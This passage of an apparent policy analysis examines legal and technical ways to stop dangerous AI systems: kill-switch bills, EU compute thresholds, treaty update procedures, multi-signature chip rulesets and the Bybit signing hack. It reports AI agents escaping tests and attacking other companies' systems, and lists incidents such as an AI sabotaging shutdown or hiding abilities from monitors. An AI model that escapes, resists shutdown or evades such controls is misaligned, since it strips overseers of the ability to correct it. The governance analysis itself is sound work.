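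### Proposals for shutdown orders

Export controls were designed for goods that cross borders, so they are awkward to use against a dangerous AI system at home. Several politicians have proposed a legal power specifically for stopping such systems.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the orders through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but could issue an order without their approval.

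The bill covers an AI system if its training used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off users or shut it down completely. The department could also consider requiring milder measures, such as reducing the computing power a system may use or going back to an earlier version.

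The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of the following outside a test:

- the system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

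The last item is broad enough to cover trivial cases, since any misbehaving program does something its developer did not intend. However, the bill limits the response by requiring an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Even with strong evidence that a disaster is coming, an official would have to find that one of these events has already happened before issuing an order.

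The exception for tests leaves a large gap. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore have given the Secretary no power over this breach, even though the breach made the bill topical.

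A company would have to obey an order "as soon as practicable". It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Customers would get a notice but could not petition, though they might depend on the system just as much as the company.

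Orders do not expire, so a mistaken shutdown could last until the Secretary or a court lifted it. If orders expired after, say, 14 days, the burden would shift to the Secretary to justify continuing them.

The weakest point may be the reporting deadline, which would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If the Secretary learned of the incident only from that report, the legal process might not begin until 15 days after the company found out. The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from the system would lose less by paying the fine than by shutting the system down, although the government could also ask a court to compel it to comply.

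In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will hold the House majority and Lieu will be part of the House leadership.

Two similar bills are before Congress, Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists both among the proposals to require kill switches. According to the analysis, only some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown, but it does not specify which, if either, of these two bills would.

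California has gone furthest among the states, but so far it has only asked for recommendations. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order telling two state agencies to recommend changes in the law by 16 November, including a way to require shutdown mechanisms. The order did not itself require a kill switch, though it was widely described as creating one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He changed course after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked other companies' systems.

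The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations released on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The cap is closer to a compute rule than the shutdown power is, because it would restrict what companies do inside their laboratories before they release anything. The announcement does not specify which official would order a shutdown, how long an order could last or who could review it. The legislature would have to settle those points, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

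Congress could also limit what California may do. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would stop states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. That list does not include shutdown orders, but a state that cannot require incident reports may not know when to order a shutdown. Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

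### Who can actually stop the machine

An order works only if it reaches somebody who can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues call these people "intervention owners" and note that they need not be the system's developer or owner. The power company can cut the electricity, the data centre can disconnect a chip or a building, a network operator can block an address, and the developer can close an account. Some of these measures are much less targeted than others.

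Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident comes from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that switch and how to contact them. Afterwards they would need to check that the order had worked. These steps can take longer than the legal formalities.

Suppose an AI agent is attacking hospitals from rented chips in Malaysia. The developer can cut it off within seconds if it sends its requests to a model on the developer's own computers, but if it runs on a stolen copy of the model, only the data centre can stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act allows orders only to the company that operates the system and offers it to customers, so the Secretary could not order the data centre to act. A US official could ask Malaysia for help or threaten the data centre's future chip supply, because the November rule also requires licences for most advanced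 chips sent to Malaysia, whoever the customers are. But refusing a licence for new chips would not stop the ones already running there.

Cutting off electricity is a poor substitute. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI system quickly. If the companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even if the power were cut, backup generators might keep the machines running, as on-site power did in two recent events when data centres lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

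Operating licences for chips would also give their issuer the power to intervene. The issuer could stop chips without knowing where they were, which neither a power company nor a court can do. But this power would be imprecise. Refusing to renew the licences of one data centre would stop every customer there, and refusing to renew them for all chips of one type would stop hospitals as well as the attacker.

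A company that owns the machines and makes the decisions has a much easier task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, about 17 times faster than a ten-minute licence. This indicates how long the technical step takes when nobody resists it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company with such a system could obey the Secretary almost at once, and nearly all of the delay would come from people noticing the incident, reporting it and deciding what to do. However, OpenAI's halt order comes from inside the company and reaches only the jobs on its own system. It would not stop a copy of a model running elsewhere, or a company that chose to carry on.

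### Changing a number in a law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP without reopening the whole law. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a rule that it writes under authority from the EU's legislators. A model trained with more compute than the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must then test it and report serious incidents, among other things.

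The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each have three months to object and can extend the period by another three. The change can be blocked by a majority of all members of Parliament or by a qualified majority in the Council, which here means 72% of the member states with 65% of the EU's population. If neither objects, the new number becomes law throughout the EU and no country can opt out. Parliament or the Council can also take this power away from the Commission.

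Three months is quick for legislation but slow for responding to an incident. The two bodies can shorten the wait by declaring early that they have no objection. However, the AI Act lacks the urgent procedure in some other EU laws, under which a delegated act applies at once and the legislators review it afterwards. If the threshold were lowered, a developer whose model newly exceeded it would have two weeks to notify the Commission and would then have to meet the extra duties, but the change would not stop any training run.

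The Commission has better tools for dealing with a single dangerous model. It can declare that the model poses systemic risk even if the training compute was below the threshold, and the developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither Parliament nor the Council has to vote on these decisions, but a developer can challenge them in the EU's courts.

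### Treaties that update their own technical rules

An international agreement on compute would be harder to change quickly, because amending a treaty normally requires each country to ratify the new text. Some treaties avoid this by separating principles from technical details. A country that ratifies the treaty also accepts a procedure for changing the details later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, shows how large the difference can be. An ordinary amendment fails if a single country votes against it, and every country that voted in favour must then ratify it. The lists of controlled chemicals are in an annex, and they change by a different route:

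1. A member sends a proposal to the head of the treaty organisation, who has 60 days to evaluate it and pass it on.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, has 90 days to recommend that the members accept or reject it.
3. If the Council recommends acceptance and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If anyone objects, the next Conference of all members decides. It seeks consensus but can approve the change with two-thirds of those voting.
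5. The change binds every member 180 days after the organisation announces the approval, unless the Council or the Conference has set a different period.

An uncontested change can therefore take up to 420 days. A member cannot opt out of the result without leaving the treaty. But any member can force a vote, and a controversial change will take longer.

The members first used this procedure to add chemicals to the lists after attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of such chemicals, and Russia made a rival proposal. The Executive Council supported the joint proposal on 14 January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February. Not all members accepted these recommendations, so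 both proposals went to the Conference, which approved the joint proposal and a revised version of Russia's by consensus in November.

Without an objection, the joint proposal could have been binding by October 2019, about eight months before it took effect in June 2020. The delay did less harm because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. The lists determine which chemicals countries must declare and open to inspection. A compute treaty could copy this arrangement, with a general ban that applies to new dangers at once and a detailed threshold that follows later. The chips could enforce only the threshold, because they cannot detect a danger that nobody has defined.

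The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a simpler procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. Members must receive a proposed "adjustment" six months before the meeting that decides on it. If they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and of the others. The adjustment normally binds all members six months after the formal notice goes out, again with no opt-out. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

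| Change | Procedure | Proposed | Agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents added to the chemical weapons lists | Annex change | October 2018 | 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 |
| Faster phase-out of HCFCs, a group of ozone-depleting chemicals | Montreal adjustment | March 2007 | September 2007 | 14 May 2008 |
| HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, added to the Montreal Protocol | Montreal amendment | 2009 | October 2016 | 1 January 2019 |

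The adjustment took about 14 months from proposal to entry into force, and the amendment took almost ten years. The United States did not ratify the amendment until October 2022. The difference depended more on which decisions countries had agreed to let others make without them than on how urgent the problem was.

Other treaties can be changed quickly because countries can opt out of the changes. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits with three-quarters of the votes, and the change normally takes effect after 90 days. A country that objects in time is not bound. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales. If a compute agreement had a similar opt-out, the countries whose training runs had prompted a rule change would opt out of it. Their chips would also need a different ruleset from everyone else's.

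In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Because better algorithms would make these thresholds obsolete, the coalition's institutions could revise them without another round of ratification.

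Procedures for changing compute rules would have to work faster than the chemical weapons procedure, which took 20 months to make the Novichok change. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, it would fall by a factor of between five and six in 20 months. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would then have to drop to about 1.8 × 10^23 to stay as strict as it was at the start.

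Countries may not accept that changing a compute limit is merely a technical matter. The chemical weapons procedure covers only administrative and technical matters, and adding a nerve agent that almost nobody makes places no burden on most members. Lowering a training cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, however, could outlaw work that a country's leading companies depend on. A government that foresaw this would want a veto over changes to the cap before it ratified the treaty, and each veto would make a quick change less likely.

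## How many approvals a rule change should need

A flexHEG chip would store two numbers that determine whether a government has a veto: *n*, the number of approvers, and *k*, the number who must sign an update. Any approver can block a change by refusing to sign if *k* equals *n*, and can rewrite the rules alone if *k* is 1.

### How a chip would count approvals

Petrie and Aarne give the check as a short piece of pseudocode. The chip starts with the update file, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a stored table of approvers and their public keys, and the number *k*. It then does the following:

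1. It computes the hash of the update file with a standard function, SHA-256.
2. It creates an empty set for the names of approvers with valid signatures.
3. It takes the next signature on the list. If the signer's name is not in the table, it discards the signature.
4. If the name is already in the set, it discards the signature as a duplicate.
5. Otherwise, it looks up the approver's public key and checks the signature against the hash. If the signature is valid, it adds the name to the set.
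6. If the set now has *k* names, it accepts the update and stops. If not, it goes back to step 3.
7. If the list runs out first, it rejects the update.

Suppose the approvers are A to G and *k* is 4. The list contains signatures from A, B, B again, X (who is not an approver), C, D, E and F, in that order, but C signed an earlier draft by mistake. The chip counts A and B, then discards B's duplicate and X's signature. C's signature fails because the earlier draft has a different hash. D and E bring the count to four, so the chip accepts the update without checking F's signature.

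Only a valid signature adds a name to the set, so if an attacker submits an invalid signature under C's name, a genuine one from C later in the list still counts. But the duplicate test compares only names, so if the table listed one public key under two names, whoever held the matching private key would have two votes.

The pseudocode has no way to vote against an update, so the chip treats an approver that objects the same as one that hasn't responded. Signatures also never expire, so one from March still counts in October even if the approver has since changed its mind. To prevent this, the approvers could put an installation deadline in the update file, where the hash would cover it.

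### Separate signatures or a joint one

The approvers could instead produce a single joint signature, called a threshold signature. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one method. It splits a private key *s* among the approvers using a random polynomial *f* of degree *k* − 1, with *f*(0) = *s*. Approver *i* receives the value *f*(*i*) as its share. Any *k* shares determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about the key.

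If *k* is 2, the polynomial is a straight line. Take *s* = 5 and *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*, so that approvers 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 8, 11 and 14. Approvers 1 and 3 could recover the key by giving their shares the weights 1.5 and −0.5, because 1.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 14 = 5. (Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a very large prime number.)

FROST uses these weights without ever assembling the key. It produces Schnorr signatures, in which the signer calculates *z* = *r* + *cs*. Here *r* is a fresh random number, and *c* is a hash of the message, the public key and a public commitment to *r*. FROST needs two rounds of messages:

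- In the first round, each participating approver publishes commitments to its own random numbers.
- In the second, each approver receives the message and everyone's commitments. It returns *z*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *c*λᵢ*s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is its share, λᵢ is its weight and *r*ᵢ comes from its random numbers.

A coordinator adds up the replies. The weighted shares add up to *s*, so the total is *r* + *cs*, just as if one person had held the whole key.

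With a threshold signature, the chip needs only one public key and checks only one signature. As *Asynchronous BFT Asset Transfer* (2024) explains, a list of ordinary signatures grows with the number of signers, while a threshold signature stays the same size. The difference in size matters little for a small group of governments. Seven signatures of a common type, Ed25519, take up 448 bytes, compared with 64 for a threshold signature.

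Unlike a FROST signature, a list also shows who approved the update. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) describes a compromise by the cryptographers Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo, in which the public cannot see who signed but the holder of a tracing key can. Secrecy could protect a small country from retaliation for its vote. But if a bad ruleset shut down thousands of data centres, governments would want to know who had approved it.

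Even a list of signers can be incomplete, because an approver's signature could be left out once enough others had signed. Petrie and Aarne note that an approver can easily prove that it signed something. To prove that it did *not* sign, it would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its private key.

The chip also cannot determine *k* or *n* from a joint signature. Someone inspecting the chip would find one public key and could not tell whether seven governments shared the private key or one official held all of it. The simplest way to set up FROST is for a trusted dealer to create the whole key, distribute the shares and promise to delete the original. Rival governments would probably insist on generating the key jointly, so that nobody ever held all of it.

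Signing jointly is also more fragile than collecting separate signatures, which each approver can provide when ready. In FROST, every approver who starts a signing session must finish it, so one who refuses can stall the session, and the coordinator must then start again without that approver. If each approver responds with probability 0.9 and the coordinator picks four without checking who is available, all four respond only 65.6% of the time. An extra protocol, ROAST, handles such failures.

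Petrie and Aarne want update signatures that are secure against quantum computers, but FROST signatures are not. ML-DSA, the US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, is harder to use when the private key is split among several parties. Kao and Chang (2026) explain in *TALUS* that an ML-DSA signer must often discard an attempt and try again because it fails a test that involves the private key. When several parties hold pieces of the key, they need extra rounds of messages to carry out this test. One existing scheme takes 16 to 29 rounds.

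Kao and Chang move the test to a preparation stage, before the parties know what they will sign, so signing takes only two rounds, or one with trusted hardware. The two-round version needs at least 2*k* − 1 parties, so seven approvers could use it with *k* = 4 but not with *k* = 5. The group must also replace its key after about 16,000 signatures, because each signature leaks a little information about the key. If the group signed one licence every ten minutes, a key would last less than four months, and each replacement would mean putting a new public key on every chip.

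None of these joint methods is a finished US standard. NIST, the US standards agency, collected 60 preview proposals for shared cryptography in 2026, including FROST and at least three ways to share ML-DSA signing. It has not yet confirmed deadlines for the full submissions.

Separate signatures seem better for changing rulesets because they show who approved, let each government sign in its own time, and let every approver use ordinary ML-DSA. Joint signatures may suit operating licences, since machines would issue these constantly and few people would care which machines took part.

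### Unanimity among a few, or a supermajority

Aarne and Petrie favour a small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, who must all sign every new ruleset. Smaller countries could form a bloc that acts as one approver. The main advantage of giving every approver a veto is that no group can abuse the chips to pursue its own political goals. A larger and more varied set of approvers makes this protection stronger.

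Requiring unanimity also lets the approver most reluctant to act on a danger decide when to restrict it. Suppose seven approvers are considering an expensive limit on training. They agree on the chance of a catastrophe, but they would accept the limit only once that chance reached 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% respectively. The group would act at 5% if it needed four approvals and at 10% if it needed five, but it would wait until 40% if it needed all seven. Adding an eighth approver to the unanimous group could raise that figure but never lower it.

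This argument by Aarne and Petrie applies only to new restrictions. Relaxing a rule also requires everyone's signature, so the *most* cautious approver decides when an old limit can be removed. As long as the current rules stay in force, requiring unanimity makes them hard to change, whether they are strict or lax. Governments would therefore have good reason to fight hardest over the first ruleset.

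Unanimity is also slow, because the group has to wait for its slowest member. Suppose seven approvers need 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24 and 72 hours to decide. Four signatures would be ready after 6 hours and all seven after 72 hours. If chips used ten-minute licences, an update could take up to 6 hours and 10 minutes with *k* = 4, or 72 hours and 10 minutes with *k* = 7.

A more dangerous problem arises if one approving state secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that this state could refuse to sign any further change and remain the only one free of the rules. Under unanimity, the other approvers could not fix the flaw without that state's consent. Aarne and Petrie think this danger could make the whole arrangement unacceptable to some major states.

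If a rule change needed only a supermajority, no single state could block the repair, but the other states could also join together to pass rules that hurt one state. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly in one country. The other countries might do this over a political quarrel, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. The rule could look neutral because it would mention only a chip design, not a country.

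Some governments might want the group to have this power because it could stop one state from becoming too dominant. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept the risk if they were unsure who would end up leading, but still expect the major states to bargain for a veto. That seems likely for the United States and China, but it is a weaker reason to give all seven members of a group a veto.

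### How many votes can block a change

Suppose *b* of the *n* approvers refuse to sign. The other *n* − *b* can still pass the update if there are at least *k* of them. The refusal therefore blocks the update only if

*n* − *b* < *k*, or equivalently *b* ≥ *n* − *k* + 1

If a change needs *k* approvals from *n* members, the smallest blocking minority is *n* − *k* + 1. Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few. In a 5-of-7 group, two refusals still leave enough members to pass an update, so blocking it takes three. Under unanimity, *n* − *k* is zero, so their formula implies that a state with no votes could block a change. The error would matter in a negotiation, because a state that bargained for exactly *n* − *k* votes would not have a veto.

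The required number of approvals, *k*, should also be more than half of *n*. If *k* were 3 in a group of seven, two separate groups of three could sign contradictory rulesets, and both would be valid. Any two groups of *k* approvers share at least 2*k* − *n* members, so at least one approver would have to sign both rulesets if *k* were 4, and at least three would if *k* were 5.

Some states could have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie mention that even a large company might have enough influence to negotiate a vote. Suppose two major powers have three votes each and five other approvers have one each, for a total of 11. If an update needs nine votes, either major power can block it, because the other approvers have only eight votes between them. No smaller approver can block an update alone, but any three can do so together. In step 6, the chip would add up votes instead of counting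 names.

This arrangement resembles the UN Security Council, where a substantive resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it. It would let the major powers protect themselves without giving every approver a veto.

### An example with seven approvers

A group also has to reach enough of its members in time. Suppose each of seven approvers is reachable with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and each one that the group reaches agrees to sign. The chance of getting at least *k* signatures is

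*P* = Σ C(7, *j*) × 0.9^*j* × 0.1^(7−*j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 7

where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* approvers from seven. All seven are reachable 47.8% of the time, exactly six 37.2% of the time and exactly five 12.4% of the time. A 5-of-7 group therefore succeeds 97.4% of the time.

The same formula gives the risk of a successful attack. Suppose an attacker has a 0.05 probability of taking full control of each approver's signing, again independently. An attacker who controls *k* approvers can pass any ruleset, and one who controls *n* − *k* + 1 can block every update.

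| Signatures needed | Enough approvers reachable | Attacker can pass a ruleset | Approvers needed to block | Attacker can block updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 0.02% (1 in 5,200) | 4 | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 1 in 166,000 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 85.0% | 1 in 9.6 million | 2 | 4.4% |
| 7 of 7 | 47.8% | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 | 30.2% |

Requiring five of the seven signatures instead of four makes a forged ruleset about 32 times less likely and lowers reliability by only 2.3 percentage points. Requiring all seven would make forgery extremely unlikely, but the group would fail to act more than half the time, and an attacker would have a 30% chance of being able to block every update, including security patches. On these figures, 5-of-7 looks like the best choice.

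Both probabilities are made up, and the result for unanimity depends heavily on the first. If every government kept officials on call day and night and was reachable 99% of the time, all seven would be available 93.2% of the time. Giving the major powers vetoes also makes the group less reliable. With the 11 votes described above and each government reachable 90% of the time, as before, the group could gather nine votes only 80.3% of the time, because both major powers would have to be reachable.

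Real disagreement would lower all the figures for success. A government that answers the phone at once may still refuse to sign.

### When approvers fail together

The calculation also assumes that approvers fail independently of one another. This is a poor assumption for governments that buy the same equipment and face the same crisis.

Suppose all seven approvers use the same signing software, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw that gives control of every copy. Each approver's total risk stays at 5%, with the shared flaw accounting for one percentage point of it. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that a communications failure cuts off all seven at once, while each approver is still reachable 90% of the time overall.

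| Signatures needed | Reachable, independent | Reachable, shared outage | Attacker can pass a ruleset, independent | Attacker can pass a ruleset, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 0.02% | 1.01% |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 94.6% | 0.0006% | 1.00% |
| 7 of 7 | 47.8% | 65.1% | almost 0% | 1.00% |

The shared software flaw makes a forged ruleset about 52 times more likely when four of the seven approvers must sign. Requiring all seven signatures reduces the risk only from 1.01% to 1.00%. Having the approvers use different software would be much better.

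The shared outage makes unanimity more reliable. Each approver is absent as often as before, but the absences now tend to fall on the same days, which leaves more days with nobody missing. Smaller quorums become less reliable, because they can cope with scattered absences but not with an outage that makes everyone absent at once. An AI incident that damaged communications could cause such an outage when a rule change was urgently needed.

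Approvers who store their keys on devices from the same manufacturer form a smaller cluster. If there are *g* of them, a flaw in those devices could give an attacker *g* votes, so *g* should be less than *k*. The flaw could also stop all of them from signing, so *g* should be no more than *n* − *k* so that the others can still approve changes. In a 4-of-7 group, no supplier should serve more than three approvers, so the group needs at least three suppliers. A 5-of-7 group is harder to fool, but losing only three approvers would block it, so each supplier could serve at most two and the group would need at least four suppliers.

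Governments can be connected in ways that inspecting their equipment would not reveal. If four close allies always voted together, a 4-of-7 rule would give their alliance control. A powerful state could also pressure several smaller approvers at once, or order a manufacturer on its territory to weaken the devices it sells them.

The chip that counts the signatures is another shared point of failure, since a flaw in its check could let in an unsigned update. Aarne and Petrie describe a possible defence for two blocs that distrust each other. Each bloc would build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs differed. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted to protect the part that compares the outputs.

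### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit with a transaction that had all the signatures it needed. The wallet holding the money required three approvals, and according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), Bybit had six authorised signers.

The thieves altered the web page that Bybit's signers used to approve transactions, without stealing any of the signers' keys. The security firm Sygnia found that they had apparently done this by taking over the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. (Lazarus is a hacking group backed by North Korea.)

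According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the altered page worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the page substituted another transaction and got it signed. It then restored the original details on the screen, so the next signer also saw the expected transfer.

The substitute transaction called a function named "transfer", which overwrote the stored address of the wallet's own program code rather than moving money, so that the wallet would run the thieves' code. The wallet checked the three signatures, which were valid, and made the change. The thieves then emptied it within 13 Ethereum blocks, or less than three minutes.

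If an attacker had needed to compromise each signer separately, with a 5% chance of success against each, they would have compromised at least three of the six in about one case in 450. But the signers all used the same web page, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out, so the thieves needed to compromise only one developer's computer. Requiring all six signatures might have delayed them, but the page could also have deceived the other three signers.

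The signers had a chance to notice the substitution on their hardware devices. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they approved the transaction without checking the full details there. But Rivas and colleagues show that those details were long strings of characters that few people could interpret. Bybit had also approved a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type a month earlier, so even a careful signer might have approved this one.

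Approvers of AI rules could make the same mistake. *Governable AI* (2025), a separate design for enforcing rules on AI systems, also proposes that several authorised people sign each ruleset. Each person would keep a private key on a USB device. A program on the signing terminal would compute the hash of the rules, and the USB device would sign whatever hash it received. An attacker who controlled the terminal could display one ruleset and send the device the hash of another.

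Each approver should therefore compute the hash on its own equipment, from a copy of the ruleset that its own experts have examined. The signing device should show the hash on its own screen, and an official should check that it matches the approver's hash before signing. If the ruleset is a compiled program, the experts should also build it from the source code themselves and check that they get an identical file. FROST's specification likewise recommends that participants check what they sign, so that nobody can use them to sign arbitrary messages.

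A matching hash proves only that the approvers are signing the file their experts examined. The experts may still have missed something, especially if they had only an hour to read it. This is another reason to prepare emergency rulesets in advance, because the experts would have more time to read them and the approvers could record the correct hashes long before they needed them.

### Different numbers for different changes

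Bybit's wallet required the same three signatures to move money and to replace its code. If replacing the code had required five, the three the thieves collected would not have been enough. Rivas and colleagues suggest going further, with a simpler wallet that could only make transfers. An AI chip, however, needs replaceable firmware because someone will eventually have to fix its bugs.

But the chip could require more signatures for new firmware than for a change within a preset range, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. For example, it might require signatures from six of seven people for new firmware, and from four of them to move a cap on training runs within the range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. With the original probabilities, the group could gather enough signatures 99.7% of the time for the cap and 85.0% for the firmware. The 85.0% rate may be acceptable if firmware changes can usually wait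 a few days.

The chip would have to determine for itself which kind of update it had received. If it relied on the sender's label, an attacker could describe new firmware as a change to the cap, much as the Bybit thieves gave their function a harmless-sounding name. The simplest solution would be to give the cap its own file, which could contain only a number.

The approvers would also have to define the range in absolute terms. If four approvers could lower the cap by up to half at a time, three updates in a row could cut it to an eighth without any single update breaking the rule. Changing the range, or the number of signatures that each kind of update needs, must require at least as many signatures as changing the firmware. Otherwise four approvers could lower the firmware requirement from six signatures to four and then replace the whole system.

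Requiring fewer approvals would also weaken any veto that a major power had negotiated. A state that could block new firmware might still be unable to stop the others from lowering the cap on training runs by a factor of 100, from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. It would probably insist on a narrower range for such changes before joining. If an emergency then called for a cut below that range, the group would need all six signatures.

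## Temporary emergency powers for a smaller group

A group that needs six signatures for a deep cut in the training cap may not collect them in time. It could instead let a few of its members act at once, on condition that they can do only a little and that it soon ends. An emergency group of this kind has four limits:

- who can act, and how many of them must sign;
- what they can do, and especially whether they can only restrict computing or also relax the rules;
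- how long the measure lasts if nobody does anything more;
- who can reverse it before then.

Leaving one of these unspecified can make the others ineffective. For example, the shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act would have no time limit.

### Should restricting be easier than relaxing?

On many factory floors any worker may press the stop button, but only a supervisor may restart the line. The same idea applied to chips rests on four premises:

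1. During an incident, acting too late costs far more than stopping something harmless.
2. A mistaken stop does little lasting damage, because the approvers can lift it.
3. Approvers who can only restrict cannot use their power to get what they want.
4. A restriction affects everyone alike, so nobody gains from it at another's expense.

If all four are true, restricting should need fewer approvals than relaxing.

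Whether delay costs more than a mistaken stop depends on how often the alarm is false and how much damage a real danger would do. Suppose a 72-hour pause in large training runs costs $5 billion and, if the danger is real, prevents $500 billion of damage. The pause is then worth its cost if the chance of real danger is above 1%. In the earlier example of seven approvers with different tolerances for risk, a group that needed three approvals would act at a 3% chance, and one that needed five would wait for 10%. At 3%, the group would pause training about 33 times for every real danger, at a total cost of about $165 billion, which is still far less than the $500 billion saved. If the damage were only $100 billion, those pauses would cost more than they saved. The premise that delay costs more than a mistaken stop is therefore true of catastrophes but not of ordinary accidents.

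The damage from a mistaken stop depends on what the chips were being used for. A company can usually resume a training run from a saved copy, losing only time and money. But if a hospital misses a diagnosis because its AI system was stopped, restarting the system doesn't undo the harm. The second premise is therefore fairly safe to rely on for large training runs, but not for chips that serve the public.

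The third premise seems even weaker. A group that can stop anything can demand concessions in exchange for not stopping it. The group can also repeat a temporary stop, and a 72-hour order renewed 122 times would last just over a year.

A restriction doesn't have to affect everyone equally. The approvers could pause all runs above 10^25 FLOP in a week when only one country has such a run under way, which would be similar to the rule against one country's chips that Aarne and Petrie worry about. One pause would lengthen a 90-day run by about 3%, which may not matter, but several pauses might decide who finishes first. A restriction can also help an attacker if it stops the AI systems that were defending against the attack.

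Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite arrangement for operating licences. A chip would keep running with a licence from any one of several major states and stop only if all of them refused. This protects owners from a political shutdown, but in an emergency any one of those states could keep its own chips running. The two arrangements could coexist, for example by requiring every major state to agree before an owner's chips are switched off indefinitely, but only a few approvers for a brief pause in large training runs.

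### Arbitrum's Security Council

The closest working examples of groups with emergency powers come from blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers keep in agreement. A blockchain's rules are software, so whoever can replace the software can change the rules for every user.

Arbitrum One is a network that processes transactions and records the results on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Holders of its ARB tokens govern it by voting through an organisation called ArbitrumDAO. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, a software change normally takes at least 42 days, including a waiting period in which users who object can withdraw their money.

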